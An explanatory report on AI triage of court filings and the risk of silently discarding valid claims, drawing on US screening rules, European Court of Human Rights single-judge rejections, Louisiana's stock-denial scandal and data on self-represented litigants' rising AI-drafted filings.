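# AI Triage of Legal Claims and the Risk of Silently Discarding Valid Ones

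## What does it mean to let AI sort legal claims?

AI triage of legal claims is the use of software to sort the papers people file with a court or tribunal (a court-like body that handles one kind of dispute, such as employment or benefits). The software sorts them by what should happen next and how soon a person should look at them. "Triage" comes from emergency medicine, where a nurse decides which patient sees the doctor first.

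Courts want this help because they receive more filings than their staff can read closely, and the number is rising. Brazil is an extreme case. It had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and each judge closed more than 2,000 cases a year, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found the case for AI strongest where backlogs and legal aid offices that cannot take on more people put the justice system under most pressure. Some courts already use AI for tasks such as classifying cases, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

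Whether sorting legal claims is clerical work depends on what happens to the filings ranked lowest. This is easier to see by first following one claim through a court that uses no software.

### One wage claim and the gates it meets

In 2023 Charles Ray Johnson, representing himself ("pro se"), sued a Days Inn hotel, its owner and a staffing company called Short Staffed Inc. in the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota. According to the court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Leave to Proceed in Forma Pauperis*, he alleged fraud, "blanket discrimination", an agreement between the two companies not to compete on wages, and a breach of the minimum wage act. He asked for $10 million and attached a pay stub showing 61 hours of work at $6 an hour.

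The clerk's office is the first to screen a claim, and in US federal courts it has limited power to turn one away. A clerk must not refuse a paper solely because it is in the wrong form. The committee that drafts the rules added this in 1991, after several districts had told their clerks to refuse papers that broke local formatting rules. Its note, printed with the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Serving and Filing Pleadings and Other Papers* (2010), gives two reasons: policing form is not a suitable job for a clerk, and a person whose paper is refused may run out of time to sue. The wording was the same in the U.S. Code in May 2026. California also has a rule, *Filing of handwritten or hand-printed forms*, that limits a clerk's grounds for refusing a form filled in by hand.

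The next step is paying the filing fee, which was $405 for a federal civil case in 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's handbook for people without lawyers, *Representing Yourself in Federal District Court*. Someone who cannot pay can ask for a waiver ("in forma pauperis" status) by swearing to their income and assets. Johnson asked for one, and the court agreed that he could not afford the fee.

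The waiver adds a third gate. Under the U.S. Code's *Proceedings in forma pauperis*, the court must dismiss a case at any time if it finds the case frivolous or malicious, if the complaint "fails to state a claim", or if it seeks money from a defendant who is legally immune. A complaint fails to state a claim if the law would offer no remedy even if every fact in it were true. In fee-waiver cases the judge checks this before the court issues a summons, so the defendant has usually not yet responded and the claimant has only the papers to make their case. The check can be slow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Standing Order for Civil Rights Cases Filed by Self-Represented Prisoners* tells prisoners, whose suits against officials go through a similar review, to expect a wait of a few weeks to a few months.

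Johnson's complaint reached this screening stage in 2024. US judges must read filings by people without lawyers generously, for their substance, a duty known as liberal construction. Even so, the judge dismissed the discrimination claim, because Johnson had not explained what the discrimination was, and the antitrust claims, because he had offered no facts about the supposed agreement. The minimum wage claims survived, mainly because of the pay stub. The federal minimum was $7.25 an hour and South Dakota's was $10.80. At $6 an hour for 61 hours, Johnson was paid about $293 less than the state minimum, a shortfall that state law doubles if the employer acted fraudulently or oppressively. His $10 million complaint therefore contained a real claim that was small and well documented. The $488 that Johnson said the owner had "shorted" him looks odd, but it equals 61 hours times the $8 gap between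 his old rate of $14 and the $6 he received.

A claim that gets this far goes to the defendant, who has 21 days to answer or to file a motion to dismiss. That motion is the fourth gate. The defendant can use it to contest the same question as the screening, which had no opposing side, and to raise new ones, such as whether the plaintiff chose the right court. If the judge dismisses the claim "without prejudice", the plaintiff may fix the complaint and try again, but a dismissal "with prejudice" ends the claim. Claims that aren't dismissed proceed to evidence and, unless the parties settle, to judgment.

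The loser can then appeal, but cannot get a fee waiver for the appeal if the trial judge certifies that it is not in good faith. The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its own cases. According to *How the justices decide … which cases to decide* (Collins, 2026), published on the legal news site SCOTUSblog, the Court granted and heard 73 of the 3,856 petitions filed in its 2024 term.

### Five jobs that go by one name

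A court can give software at least five jobs at these gates. People call all of them triage, but their risks are very different.

Checking form is the most modest kind of sorting. In Texas, software checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. It got about 60% right at first and almost 95% after staff had corrected it for a while, which the National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes as better than human performance. Schlegel's *The Order of Work*, a judge's plan for court technology, goes further and would put every filing through automatic checks of procedural rules, page limits, deadlines and citations. Deadlines are sometimes harder to check than page limits. The handbook from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania cautions that whether a time limit bars a lawsuit is a legal question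 that may take research.

Classifying a claim by subject determines which team, track or specialist judge gets the case. A report on UK tribunals, covered by the Law Gazette, proposed using machine learning to do this, and also to flag missing evidence and suggest a type of hearing. Johnson's complaint is hard to classify this way because it mentions fraud, discrimination, antitrust and wages. A classifier that has to pick one label could easily pick the label for a claim that the judge dismissed.

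Ranking claims by urgency puts an eviction due next week, for example, ahead of a contract dispute. *A Comprehensive Framework for Efficient Court Case Management and Prioritization* (2025) proposes this kind of ordering to cut India's backlog. Ferrari and colleagues group such systems with legal research and drafting tools, which affect a judge's core work, rather than with tools for office administration.

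Summarising is less safe than it looks, because although the judge still decides, the decision is based on the summary. An accurate one-page summary of Johnson's allegations that left out the attachment would make the case look hopeless.

The last job is to recommend rejecting a claim as inadmissible, out of time or without legal basis. An advisory board of the Council of Europe wrote in 2025 that automated tools can check almost instantly whether a case is admissible, which frees staff time. A person may still sign the rejection, but how much protection the signature gives depends on whether that person opened the filing or only read the recommendation.

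### How a ranking turns into a rejection

Only the last of these jobs explicitly involves rejecting claims, but ranking them can have the same effect. Suppose an office receives 100 filings a week and its staff can read 80. If they read in order of arrival, the queue grows by 20 a week and waits get longer, but they eventually read every filing. Someone who files at the end of week 40 waits about ten weeks.

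Now suppose that software scores each filing for urgency and the staff always take the highest score next. Each week's new filings include 80 that score above the bottom fifth, and those 80 use up all the reading time. A filing in the bottom fifth never comes up, in that week or any later one. After 40 weeks both offices have 800 unread filings. In the first office they are the 800 newest, and the staff will get to them. In the second they are the 800 with the lowest scores, and as long as filings keep arriving at the same rate the staff never will. Nobody there decided to reject anything. (Raising a filing's score the longer it waits would fix this, at the price of making some urgent filings wait too.)

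The Supreme Court has long sorted petitions in a similar way, with people instead of software. Seven of the nine justices share a pool of law clerks, and one clerk writes a memo on each petition recommending whether to take the case. Any justice can then put the petition on the "discuss list". The rest go on what Collins calls the "dead list", and the Court denies them automatically, without discussion, a vote or an explanation. The justices say about 97% of petitions fail without joint discussion, and the Federalist Society's *The Supreme Court's Shrunken Discuss List* interprets that figure as referring to this process.

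The comparison is limited because a clerk reads each petition, and the clerks of the two justices outside the pool review them separately. The Court also picks cases mainly to settle unresolved legal questions, so a denial is not a ruling on the petitioner's claim. A trial court cannot choose its cases that way, and if nobody there reaches a wage complaint, nobody has judged it.

Ferrari and colleagues report that the Brazilian judiciary's 2025 rules on court AI prohibit systems that rank people in ways that affect their access to legal rights.

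### Two ways to be wrong

To identify errors, we need a standard for the right answer. Here, a valid claim is one that a careful human reader applying the law would let go forward, whether or not it eventually wins. Johnson's minimum wage claims were valid in this sense when the judge let them through, even if the hotel later turned out to have a good defence.

A careful reader can do more than accept or reject a complaint. When a person without a lawyer seems to have a valid claim but has written a defective complaint, a court may point out the obvious defects and invite a new version, according to *Pro Se Case Management for Nonprisoner Civil Litigation*, the Federal Judicial Center's guide for federal judges. In the Eastern District of New York, staff attorneys draft orders that do this. A complaint that a few sentences of guidance would fix should therefore count as valid. Careful readers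 will also disagree about borderline complaints, which makes errors hard to count.

With that standard in place, a sorting step can come out in four ways:

| | A careful reader would let the claim go forward | A careful reader would reject the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The sorting step sends it to a person** | Valid claim, correctly referred | Needless referral (false positive) |
| **The sorting step rejects it or leaves it unread** | Missed claim (false negative) | Claim without merit, correctly set aside |

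The bottom row contains all the discarded filings, both those the software was right to set aside and those it got wrong, and from the outside they look the same. A single accuracy figure, like the 95% from Texas, combines two errors: sending bad filings to staff and blocking good ones. A system could reach 95% while making mostly one error or the other, and the difference matters greatly to the people whose valid filings are blocked.

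The two errors also differ in who notices them. A judge who opens a needless referral sees within minutes that the claim is hopeless, and may well complain to whoever runs the software. The judge never sees a missed claim, and the defendant, who may not even know about the suit, has no reason to object. The claimant knows that the case went nowhere but, without a lawyer or an explanation, has little means of telling whether the rejection was a mistake.

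This imbalance matters for any system that improves through feedback, because the complaints all come from one side. If the people in charge adjust the software whenever a judge complains, it will gradually reject more claims, and its record will seem to improve. The Texas staff improved their system by reviewing its decisions, and they spent less time on review as it got better. That is sensible for checking form. For rejections on the merits, cutting back review would remove the only people in a position to notice a valid claim that was rejected.

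### When a discard is silent

A silent discard is the rejection of a valid claim when all three of these conditions hold: no person read the claim, the claimant got no usable reason, and nobody counts such errors. A wrong decision alone is an ordinary event in any legal system, since human judges reject valid claims too.

A case from Maine shows the difference. In 2016 a woman sued a home health care company in federal court over a final paycheck she said it owed her. A magistrate judge, who handles the early stages of cases and recommends rulings to a district judge, read her complaint, waived her filing fee and recommended dismissal. His *Order Granting Leave to Proceed in Forma Pauperis*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, explains in a short paragraph that he saw no basis for a federal court to hear the case and that the claim seemed to belong in state court.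 The order ends with a notice that she had fourteen days to object and have the district judge consider the matter afresh.

He may have been wrong. A worker who receives nothing for her last week has arguably earned less than the federal minimum wage for that week, depending on the hours the paycheck covered, and that is the kind of federal claim that allowed Johnson's case to proceed. He also recommended dismissal with prejudice, which normally ends a claim for good, while suggesting that she take it to another court. But we can make these criticisms because he read the complaint and wrote down his reasons, and she could make them herself while they could still affect the outcome. If a program had scored her complaint as low priority and left it at the end of a queue, she would have had no ruling to object to.

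Removing any one of the three conditions gives someone a chance to notice the mistake. A person who reads the claim can catch it before the rejection, a claimant who is given a usable reason can contest it afterwards, and a court that counts its errors can at least learn that it is making them.

A court that gives software any of the five jobs therefore has to decide three things. The first is how many missed claims it will accept, and at which gates, in return for how many hours of reading saved. The second is how it will audit discarded claims to find out how many were valid, since the court's ordinary work won't reveal them. The third is what appeal it owes people whose claims were discarded, including the notice and reasons they would need to appeal.

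## How do courts turn claims away without AI, and what has gone wrong?

Courts were screening out claims long before anyone proposed using software to do it. US judges must dismiss some cases before the defendant has heard of them, and the European Court of Human Rights rejects most of its applications in a few standard sentences. Most of this screening is lawful, and courts have good reasons for it. But one Louisiana court cut and pasted its rulings on prisoners' petitions, and the man who prepared them said that for years no judge had read the petitions.

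### Screening that US law requires

Someone who pays nothing to sue has less reason to hold back a hopeless case. Congress therefore allowed federal judges to dismiss fee-waiver cases that were frivolous or malicious, as the US Justice Department explained in a brief to the Supreme Court. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996, passed partly to discourage frivolous suits by prisoners, made these dismissals mandatory.

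The same Act added failure to state a claim as a separate ground for dismissal. Seven years earlier, the Supreme Court had distinguished that defect from frivolousness in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989), summarised on the legal website Justia. An inmate alleged that prison officials had denied him medical treatment and had moved him to a worse cellhouse without a hearing when his condition stopped him working. The trial court dismissed the case as frivolous, without waiting for a motion, because the complaint failed to state a claim. The Supreme Court held that a complaint can fail to state a claim and still be arguable, and that a plaintiff with an arguable case should normally get a warning and a chance to fix the complaint.

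A companion statute, the U.S. Code's *Screening* (2022), covers prisoners who sue a government body or its staff, whether or not they pay the fee. It requires the court to review the complaint before docketing it, if feasible, and otherwise as soon as practicable. The judge must then "identify cognizable claims", meaning claims a court can hear, or dismiss all or part of the complaint. This wording makes looking for valid claims part of the judge's job.

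Under the rule of liberal construction, judges hold a complaint written without a lawyer to a looser standard than one a lawyer drafted. The Supreme Court applied that standard in *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), when it revived an Illinois prisoner's suit over his solitary confinement. A federal court in California applied the rule to the screening of a prisoner's complaint in *Harris v. Randle* (2019), which the legal research company Alexi excerpts. The judge considers what the alleged facts would amount to in law, whatever label the prisoner put on them. The judge may not supply missing facts, which is why Johnson's discrimination claim against the hotel failed. Even so, the judge must read badly written filings most carefully, and a quick skim is not enough.

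Judges delegate some of this reading. Federal appeals courts employ staff attorneys, who work for the whole court rather than one judge and typically handle the appeals of people without lawyers. They read the papers, write a memo and often draft the ruling. Three judges then decide, usually without hearing argument. Clerks do similar work in state courts. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in a 2023 investigation of the Louisiana court that clerks who get prisoners' own petitions tend to recommend dismissal on technical grounds, which spares them from untangling a poor argument. A clerk can establish in a minute that a prisoner missed a deadline, but might need a day to find out whether his trial lawyer ignored important evidence. A judge who reads only the memo may therefore learn about the missed deadline but not about the evidence.

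Most petitions to the US Supreme Court come from people who ask not to pay the fee. In 1962 one came from Clarence Earl Gideon, who was in a Florida prison for breaking into a poolroom. He wrote it by hand, in pencil. The trial judge had refused him a lawyer because Florida provided them only in capital cases, and Gideon argued that the Constitution entitled him to one. The Court's precedent was against him, but the justices took the case, appointed a lawyer to argue it and in 1963 ruled for him unanimously. At his second trial, with a lawyer defending him, the jury acquitted him. The petition looked hopeless on a quick look because it was handwritten, came from a prisoner and contradicted existing law, so someone had to read it to see that the law might be wrong.

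For every petition like Gideon's, court staff read thousands that fail. ProPublica, which has criticized the Louisiana judges, acknowledges that even liberal courts struggle with the number of prisoner petitions that lack merit. People without lawyers lose most of their cases in other courts too. The time staff spend on hopeless petitions makes people with good ones wait longer.

### Four sentences from Strasbourg

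The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, faces this trade-off on a larger scale. It hears complaints that one of 46 countries has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. By 2010 its backlog was severe, and an amendment to the treaty, Protocol No. 14, allowed a single judge to reject an application as inadmissible. Some grounds for rejection are formal, such as a missed deadline. But an application is also inadmissible if it is "manifestly ill-founded", which requires the judge to assess whether the complaint has any merit.

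In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found 25,557 applications inadmissible, 67% of the 38,260 it disposed of judicially, according to a blog post by the legal scholar Eva Brems (2024). A judge sitting alone issues most of these rejections, in a standard text of four sentences. The applicant learns only that a judge found the application inadmissible and on what ground. The Court leaves these decisions out of its public database, so scholars can't study them.

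The Court's defenders point to its workload. One reader who commented on Brems's post put its output at about 1,100 judgments a year, covering some 3,000 applications, with tens of thousands still pending. Good cases that aren't urgent wait years, and the Court clears meritless ones quickly to keep the backlog under control. Another commenter explained that the Convention's right to a reasoned decision covers rulings on civil rights and criminal charges, and that the Court's case law treats its own admissibility decisions as neither. The commenter called this a poor justification for giving so little reasoning.

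Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether a rejection was careful. Brems describes the case of Pia Deleuran, a Danish lawyer. A television report had carried a fathers' association's allegations that certain lawyers, including Deleuran, encouraged clients to make false statements in custody disputes. She lost in the Danish courts and applied to Strasbourg under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and reputation, attaching a twelve-page opinion from a media law expert. The single judge instead rejected a complaint under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, the right on the other side of the dispute. The wrong article may have been a typing error, or someone may have misunderstood the whole case. Deleuran wrote to the Court's president and got no reply. The Court can reopen manifestly wrong decisions under a procedure set out in its rulings from 2005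 and 2012, but a commenter who mentioned the procedure called it little known.

*European Court of Human Rights single-judge decisions (still) deny justice* (Loveland, 2020) looks for errors by following rejected applicants to the committees that monitor United Nations human rights treaties. A single judge of the European Court rejected the application of Sonia Yaker, whom a French court had convicted for wearing a niqab in public. The UN Human Rights Committee later found that France had violated her freedom of religion. This is limited evidence that the judge missed a valid claim, because the European Court upheld the French ban in 2014 and the two bodies disagree about the law.

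Two of Loveland's other cases concern people who feared removal from the Netherlands to Rwanda. The Strasbourg Court's decisions were so short that the Dutch government had to guess at the grounds. The UN Committee against Torture took the cases because it could not tell how thoroughly the Court had examined them, but it found no violation in either, so a rejection without reasons can still be correct. In 2017 the Court promised more detailed reasoning, but one reader of Loveland's article, Jurij Toplak, wrote that nine of the ten single-judge rejections he had seen in 2020 contained none. Another reader, Lewis Graham, who has also criticised such decisions, doubted that the Court could manage without the procedure when some strong cases take a decade.

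It is also unclear how much the single judge does. If the Court's 46 judges had shared the 2023 rejections equally, each would have signed about 550 that year on top of their other work. Andrew Tickell's Oxford doctoral thesis traced the filtering up to about 2014, and in *The bureaucratic court* he concluded that the Court's administrative staff had quietly taken over more and more of it, leaving the judges with only superficial responsibility. The typical Strasbourg rejection is therefore not fully silent in the sense used here, since a trained person has presumably opened the file. But the applicant still gets no usable reason, and no one has published a count of how many rejections were wrong.

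### Fifteen stock rulings in Louisiana

Louisiana has five regional appeal courts, including the Fifth Circuit in Gretna, near New Orleans, which is separate from the federal court of the same name. Prisoners who have lost their first appeal can ask such a court to look at their case again, for example because they have new evidence or their trial lawyer did a bad job. At this stage, the state no longer gives them a lawyer unless they are under a death sentence. State law requires three judges to review each petition.

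In February 1994, Judge Edward Dufresne proposed that the Fifth Circuit's three-judge panels stop ruling on prisoners' own petitions unless a petition was "special or unusual". He would oversee the rest himself. The minutes of the judges' monthly meeting record the proposal in two sentences, though the judges discussed the court's computer system at length. Dufresne's former law clerk told ProPublica that choosing three judges for each of hundreds of petitions had become cumbersome.

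That is a poor excuse, because the court had received only 235 such petitions in the previous year. This was the fewest of the five courts, while the court that covers New Orleans had received 1,031. If three judges had read each petition, each of the court's eight judges (its size in 2007) would have read fewer than two a week.

The work went to the staff director, Jerrold Peterson. He wrote a list of 15 rulings, most of them one or two sentences long and vague enough to fit almost any claim, and his assistant pasted them in. Louie Schexnayder, a prisoner whose petitions the court had denied, later put the list before the US Supreme Court. According to his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Schexnayder, 2019), every ruling on the list was a denial except one for prisoners who only wanted a copy of a court document. The list therefore gave Peterson no way to let a petition go forward, however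 carefully he read it.

Three judges' names appeared on the rulings. Peterson later wrote that one judge signed without looking at the petition and the other two did not know it existed. The court's records show at least 5,000 of these petitions over 12 years.

The court also made money from these petitions. Louisiana courts generally charged about $50 for each one, usually paid by the parish (Louisiana's version of a county) where the trial took place. By 1999 the Fifth Circuit was charging $300. It received the same fee whether or not a judge read the petition, and denying one unread took far less time. ProPublica found that the court collected at least $1.7 million, which the judges could spend at their discretion. Schexnayder gives a total of $75,000, but at $300 each that would cover only 250 petitions, so the higher figure fits the court's records better. The Marshall Project's *His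 Appeal in Louisiana Was a Sham Proceeding* reports that the court also cited the denials when it asked state legislators for more funding.

Nathan Brown's petition was one of them. In 1997 a woman fought off an attacker outside Brown's apartment building. Sheriff's deputies brought Brown, one of the few Black tenants, to her in handcuffs. She couldn't identify him by sight, so they let her smell him, because her attacker had had a strong body odour. Brown smelled of soap, and she later suggested that he must have showered. A jury convicted him of attempted aggravated rape after a one-day trial. With another prisoner's help, he spent months on a petition arguing that his lawyer should have insisted on a DNA test. The court denied it a week later in a single sentence that did not address any of his claims.

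Other prisoners had noticed the same thing. The state penitentiary at Angola has a good law library where inmates help each other with petitions, so they could compare the courts' answers. Other appeal courts took months, while the Fifth Circuit answered within days, and its denials used the same wording with only the names and dates changed. The prisoners suspected the truth but could not prove it. Schexnayder appealed one denial to the state supreme court, which also turned him down without giving reasons. Although prisoners could appeal, the practice was not exposed that way for 13 years.

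Peterson himself provided the proof. In May 2007 the judges fired him for trying to sway a case in favour of a defence lawyer, Karla Baker, with whom he had had a relationship. He wrote to the judges, the commission that investigates judicial misconduct and the New Orleans newspaper, and then killed himself in his office. He said he had prepared the ruling on every petition from a prisoner without a lawyer, and a judge had signed it "without so much as a glance".

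Peterson had just lost his job, which is a reason to treat his account with caution, but the minutes and the list of rulings support it. Former staff also told ProPublica that the arrangement was an open secret at the courthouse. Neither the court nor the three surviving judges responded to ProPublica's questions. A few months after Peterson's death, the court went back to using three-judge panels without telling the prisoners whose claims it had rejected. They found out because Peterson had given Baker copies of the minutes and the list, and she took them to the prison at Angola.

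### The same court looks again

Within three months 299 prisoners had asked the Louisiana Supreme Court for relief, and many wanted judges from outside the Fifth Circuit to review their cases. The justices sent the petitions back to the Fifth Circuit under a plan its own judges had proposed. *State v. Cordero* (2008) assigned the petitions to random panels of three, drawn from five judges who had not signed the denials and who would work only with their own staff. Justice Weimer dissented in part. He would have used other appeal courts or appointed three outside judges, "to avoid any appearance of impropriety". Justice Kimball replied that hiring retired judges and staff would cost about $200,000. She also made the fairer point that many of these convictions had already had a full review on first appeal. Schexnayder worked out the cost at $669 a petition, a little over twice what the court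 had charged to deny one.

Another 155 petitions followed, bringing the total to 454. The re-review took three years. The panels found that the stock denials had been correct, apart from about a dozen procedural mistakes. None of the first 299 prisoners won relief, according to Law360's *High Court Rebuff Highlights Post-Conviction Quagmire*.

Most of the 454 petitions were probably weak, as most such petitions are everywhere. But the judges who said so had reasons not to find a serious error, which would have strengthened any misconduct case against their colleagues and exposed the court to lawsuits. Schexnayder pointed out that one of the five judges had presided at his trial and another had prosecuted him, although neither sat on his panel.

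Brown's case tests the re-review directly. The panel considered his complaint about the missing DNA test and decided that the omission was within his lawyer's trial strategy. Lawyers from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, later compelled the district attorney to send the victim's dress for testing. The DNA belonged to another man, a convicted felon, and Brown went free in 2014 after nearly 17 years.

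Brown needed a court willing to order a test, but the panel read his claim and rejected it. A judge who had opened the petition the first time might have done the same, so it would be wrong to blame his lost years entirely on the stock rulings.

ProPublica counts at least five exonerations among people whose claims the court denied in those years. The Marshall Project counts eight and Schexnayder nine, but many of the nine had lawyers, and Peterson's system handled only prisoners without lawyers. Even the lowest figure leaves out innocent people who could not be cleared, for instance because the evidence was gone, and people who challenged an unlawful sentence.

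Death penalty cases suggest how many more errors courts can find when they review cases closely. Louisiana gives people on death row lawyers for all their appeals, and judges have overturned 82% of the state's death sentences since 1976. The rate for other prisoners would surely be lower, because capital trials have extra rules that create more grounds for reversal, but the same police forces, prosecutors and trial courts handled their cases.

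A 1996 law requires federal judges to defer to state court rulings on prisoners' claims unless those rulings were unreasonable, and the lower federal courts applied it to the re-review as well. Schexnayder, who had filed 11 petitions under the old system, asked the US Supreme Court whether rulings like these deserved deference, but the Court declined to hear his case on December 9, 2019. In *Louie M. Schexnayder, Jr. v. Darrel Vannoy, Warden*, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the re-review raised "serious due process concerns" and that she expected lower courts to examine the question once someone properly raised it. She did not dissent, because Schexnayder had not clearly made the argument in the lower courts.

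A footnote to his petition gives the reason he hadn't. He had asked for "plain error" review throughout because he thought "plain" meant ordinary. To a lawyer it means obvious, and he wanted a fresh look at his claims. Liberal construction is meant for this kind of mistake, but it did not help him. ProPublica reports that the 454 prisoners have exhausted their appeals, so the lower courts will not get the chance Sotomayor described.

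### What a machine would repeat, and what it would hide

Louisiana had all the conditions for a silent discard. Peterson may have read some petitions, but he could not help the prisoners who wrote them. The stock sentences gave prisoners nothing to contest, and nobody counted the mistakes.

This was harder to notice because most petitions fail anyway. If a careful panel would let 3 petitions in 100 go forward, a court that denies all of them agrees with that panel 97% of the time. At 235 petitions a year, that court would deny about seven that should have gone forward, and no legislator or higher court is likely to notice. Software that rejected every petition would have the same 97% agreement rate, so it would look excellent in a report on its accuracy.

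A judge's name on a program's recommendation could also persuade outsiders that the judge had considered the case, just as three judges' names on a ruling persuaded them that all three had. Courts that report the number of cases they close would still be rewarded for speed. If someone exposed the errors, the court would be tempted to review its own system to save money and embarrassment.

The same warning signs might not appear when courts use AI. Prisoners became suspicious because the answers came too fast and all sounded alike. A language model can write each claimant a different paragraph that mentions the facts of their case, and a court can delay releasing its decisions so their speed doesn't raise suspicion. The prisoners at Angola could also compare their letters in the library, while workers with wage claims or tenants facing eviction mostly never meet.

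Software also would not be moved by conscience, as Peterson was after more than a decade. But it has one advantage over him, because a court can run it again. Outside reviewers could give it the same filings a second time, or petitions that judges are known to have granted, and see which ones it rejects. For that, the court would have to keep the filings and the exact version of the software.

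## How do people without lawyers fare, and what has AI drafting changed?

People without lawyers rarely win in US federal courts, but the reasons are much less clear. If they lose because their claims are hopeless, software that skims their filings and silently discards some of them can do little harm. Since 2023, AI drafting has changed both the number of these cases and how the complaints look.

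### The record before AI

*Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (Mitchell Levy, 2018) used federal court records of civil case outcomes and legal representation. It found that plaintiffs who represent themselves win fewer than one in twenty of the cases that reach a judgment for one side or the other. When both sides have lawyers, plaintiffs win about half of such cases.

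Levy spends most of his article on whether trial courts can improve on this without paying for lawyers. Many have tried, by letting people without lawyers file electronically and talk to court staff about their cases, and by telling them where to find help. Levy compared similar cases in courts with and without such reforms and found no significant difference in outcomes. He then compared the Eastern District of New York, which had reformed its whole process for these litigants, with neighbouring districts before and after the change. Win rates did not improve there either, although judges and clerks had said they believed such reforms worked.

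The claims may have been valid even though they failed in courts that offered help, because the help was modest. A plaintiff with an electronic filing account may still not know which facts the law requires. The comparison between courts is also weaker than it sounds, because 90% of the federal trial courts that answered a 2011 survey had already adopted at least one reform, leaving few courts without reforms to compare with.

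Employment discrimination cases have been studied most closely. *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization* (Nielsen, Nelson and Lancaster, 2010) followed lawsuits filed in federal court from 1988 to 2003. It used case filings, which include the cases that end quietly and seldom produce a published opinion. About half of the cases settled early, and only about 2 in 100 ended with the plaintiff winning at trial. Counting only trial wins would therefore miss nearly everyone who got something from suing.

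The same team could also compare the lawsuits with an outside assessment of their merit. A worker must normally complain to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency, before suing for discrimination. According to the American Bar Foundation's *Uncertain Justice* (2008), the researchers matched 85% of the lawsuits to an EEOC file, and for cases from 1995 onward they could see the priority code the agency had given the complaint. That code is only a rough signal of merit because the EEOC is itself overloaded. It received 1.6 million complaints between 1988 and 2003.

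### What a lawyer changes

Myrick, Nelson and Nielson found that plaintiffs in these discrimination cases did significantly worse without a lawyer. But such comparisons mix the help lawyers give with their tendency to pick clients who were likely to win anyway. In 2010, the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur pulled together the older studies and found that people with lawyers were anywhere from 17% to 1,380% more likely to get a good result, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate. She later found that lawyers made the most difference where the procedure was simple for a lawyer but not for anyone else, and where having a lawyer present got the court to follow its own rules.

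Lawyers choose their clients, so researchers use random assignment to separate the effect of a lawyer's work from the effect of that choice. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak reported the first in a series of these trials in 2012. People in Massachusetts who were contesting a ruling on their unemployment benefits asked a law school clinic for help, and a random draw decided who was offered a student representative. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether they won, and it delayed the decision by about two weeks. Most claimants won either way. One likely reason is that the judges in these hearings ask many of the questions themselves, so a claimant doesn't need to know how to present a case.

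Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy then ran a trial, published in 2013, with tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. Every tenant got some help, such as instruction on filling in the court's forms, and a randomly chosen half were also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of that half kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. But the team found no clear difference in a similar trial in a Massachusetts housing court.

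These results conflict partly because a lawyer can change the outcome only for someone who would lose without one and has something to argue. Few of the unemployment claimants would have lost without a lawyer. The legal aid lawyers in the district court had looked for tenants they thought a lawyer could help, which probably explains part of the gap between the two eviction trials.

In the district court study, about two-thirds of the tenants with only limited help lost their homes, and full representation would have saved roughly half of those homes. All of these tenants had the same outcome on paper, so a recorded loss doesn't distinguish those a lawyer could have helped from the rest. The half that could have been saved is not an exact count of valid defences, because some represented tenants may have kept their homes through their lawyer's bargaining rather than because the law was on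 their side. The tenants were also not a random sample of people who lose without a lawyer, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of all such people had a case.

### The rise since 2023

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), doctoral students Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal year 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The yearly number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 to 41,490.

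The whole rise came from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer about doubled, to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. Filings grew in areas where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, but hardly at all in areas like patents. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year before AI.

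Courts feel this mostly through the paperwork in each case. Each motion, response, order or scheduled hearing adds an entry to the court's log, called the docket. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. This was because entries per case had risen from 16.9 to 23.3 and, by the same figures, the number of cases per court had risen by nearly 90%. Entries per case also rose where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are adding to the paperwork too.

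An unusual surge of cases in Vermont illustrates how AI can bring people into court. The federal court there used to get about 45 self-represented cases a year but got 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new ones came from immigrants who wanted a judge to order the government to decide their applications, which had sometimes been pending for two years or more. Online groups had shared instructions for filing. The instructions in one widely shared guide were to have Microsoft's Copilot write the first draft and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to fix it. Shah and Levy consider these legitimate cases, each about a specific person's delayed application.

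#### Is AI the cause?

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023, 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and came from an archive that underrepresents people without them, so the share among self-represented plaintiffs is probably higher than 18%.

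Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes Shah and Levy's paper on several grounds, including that they cannot prove AI caused the rise. This objection is correct, and Shah and Levy acknowledge it. Everyone got access to chatbots at once, so the only comparison is with earlier years. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts made the same point in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, saying that nobody has yet answered whether AI is driving litigation that would otherwise not have come to court.

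The critique's own explanations fit the numbers less well. One is rising household debt, since people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But that would mainly add self-represented defendants, and their number fell. Hard times can also leave plaintiffs unable to afford a lawyer, and self-represented filings did rise around the Great Recession, by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013 according to Tashea, or by 42% from 2008 to 2012 according to the critique. Both increases were much smaller than the recent one, which took filings to 79% above their long-run average.

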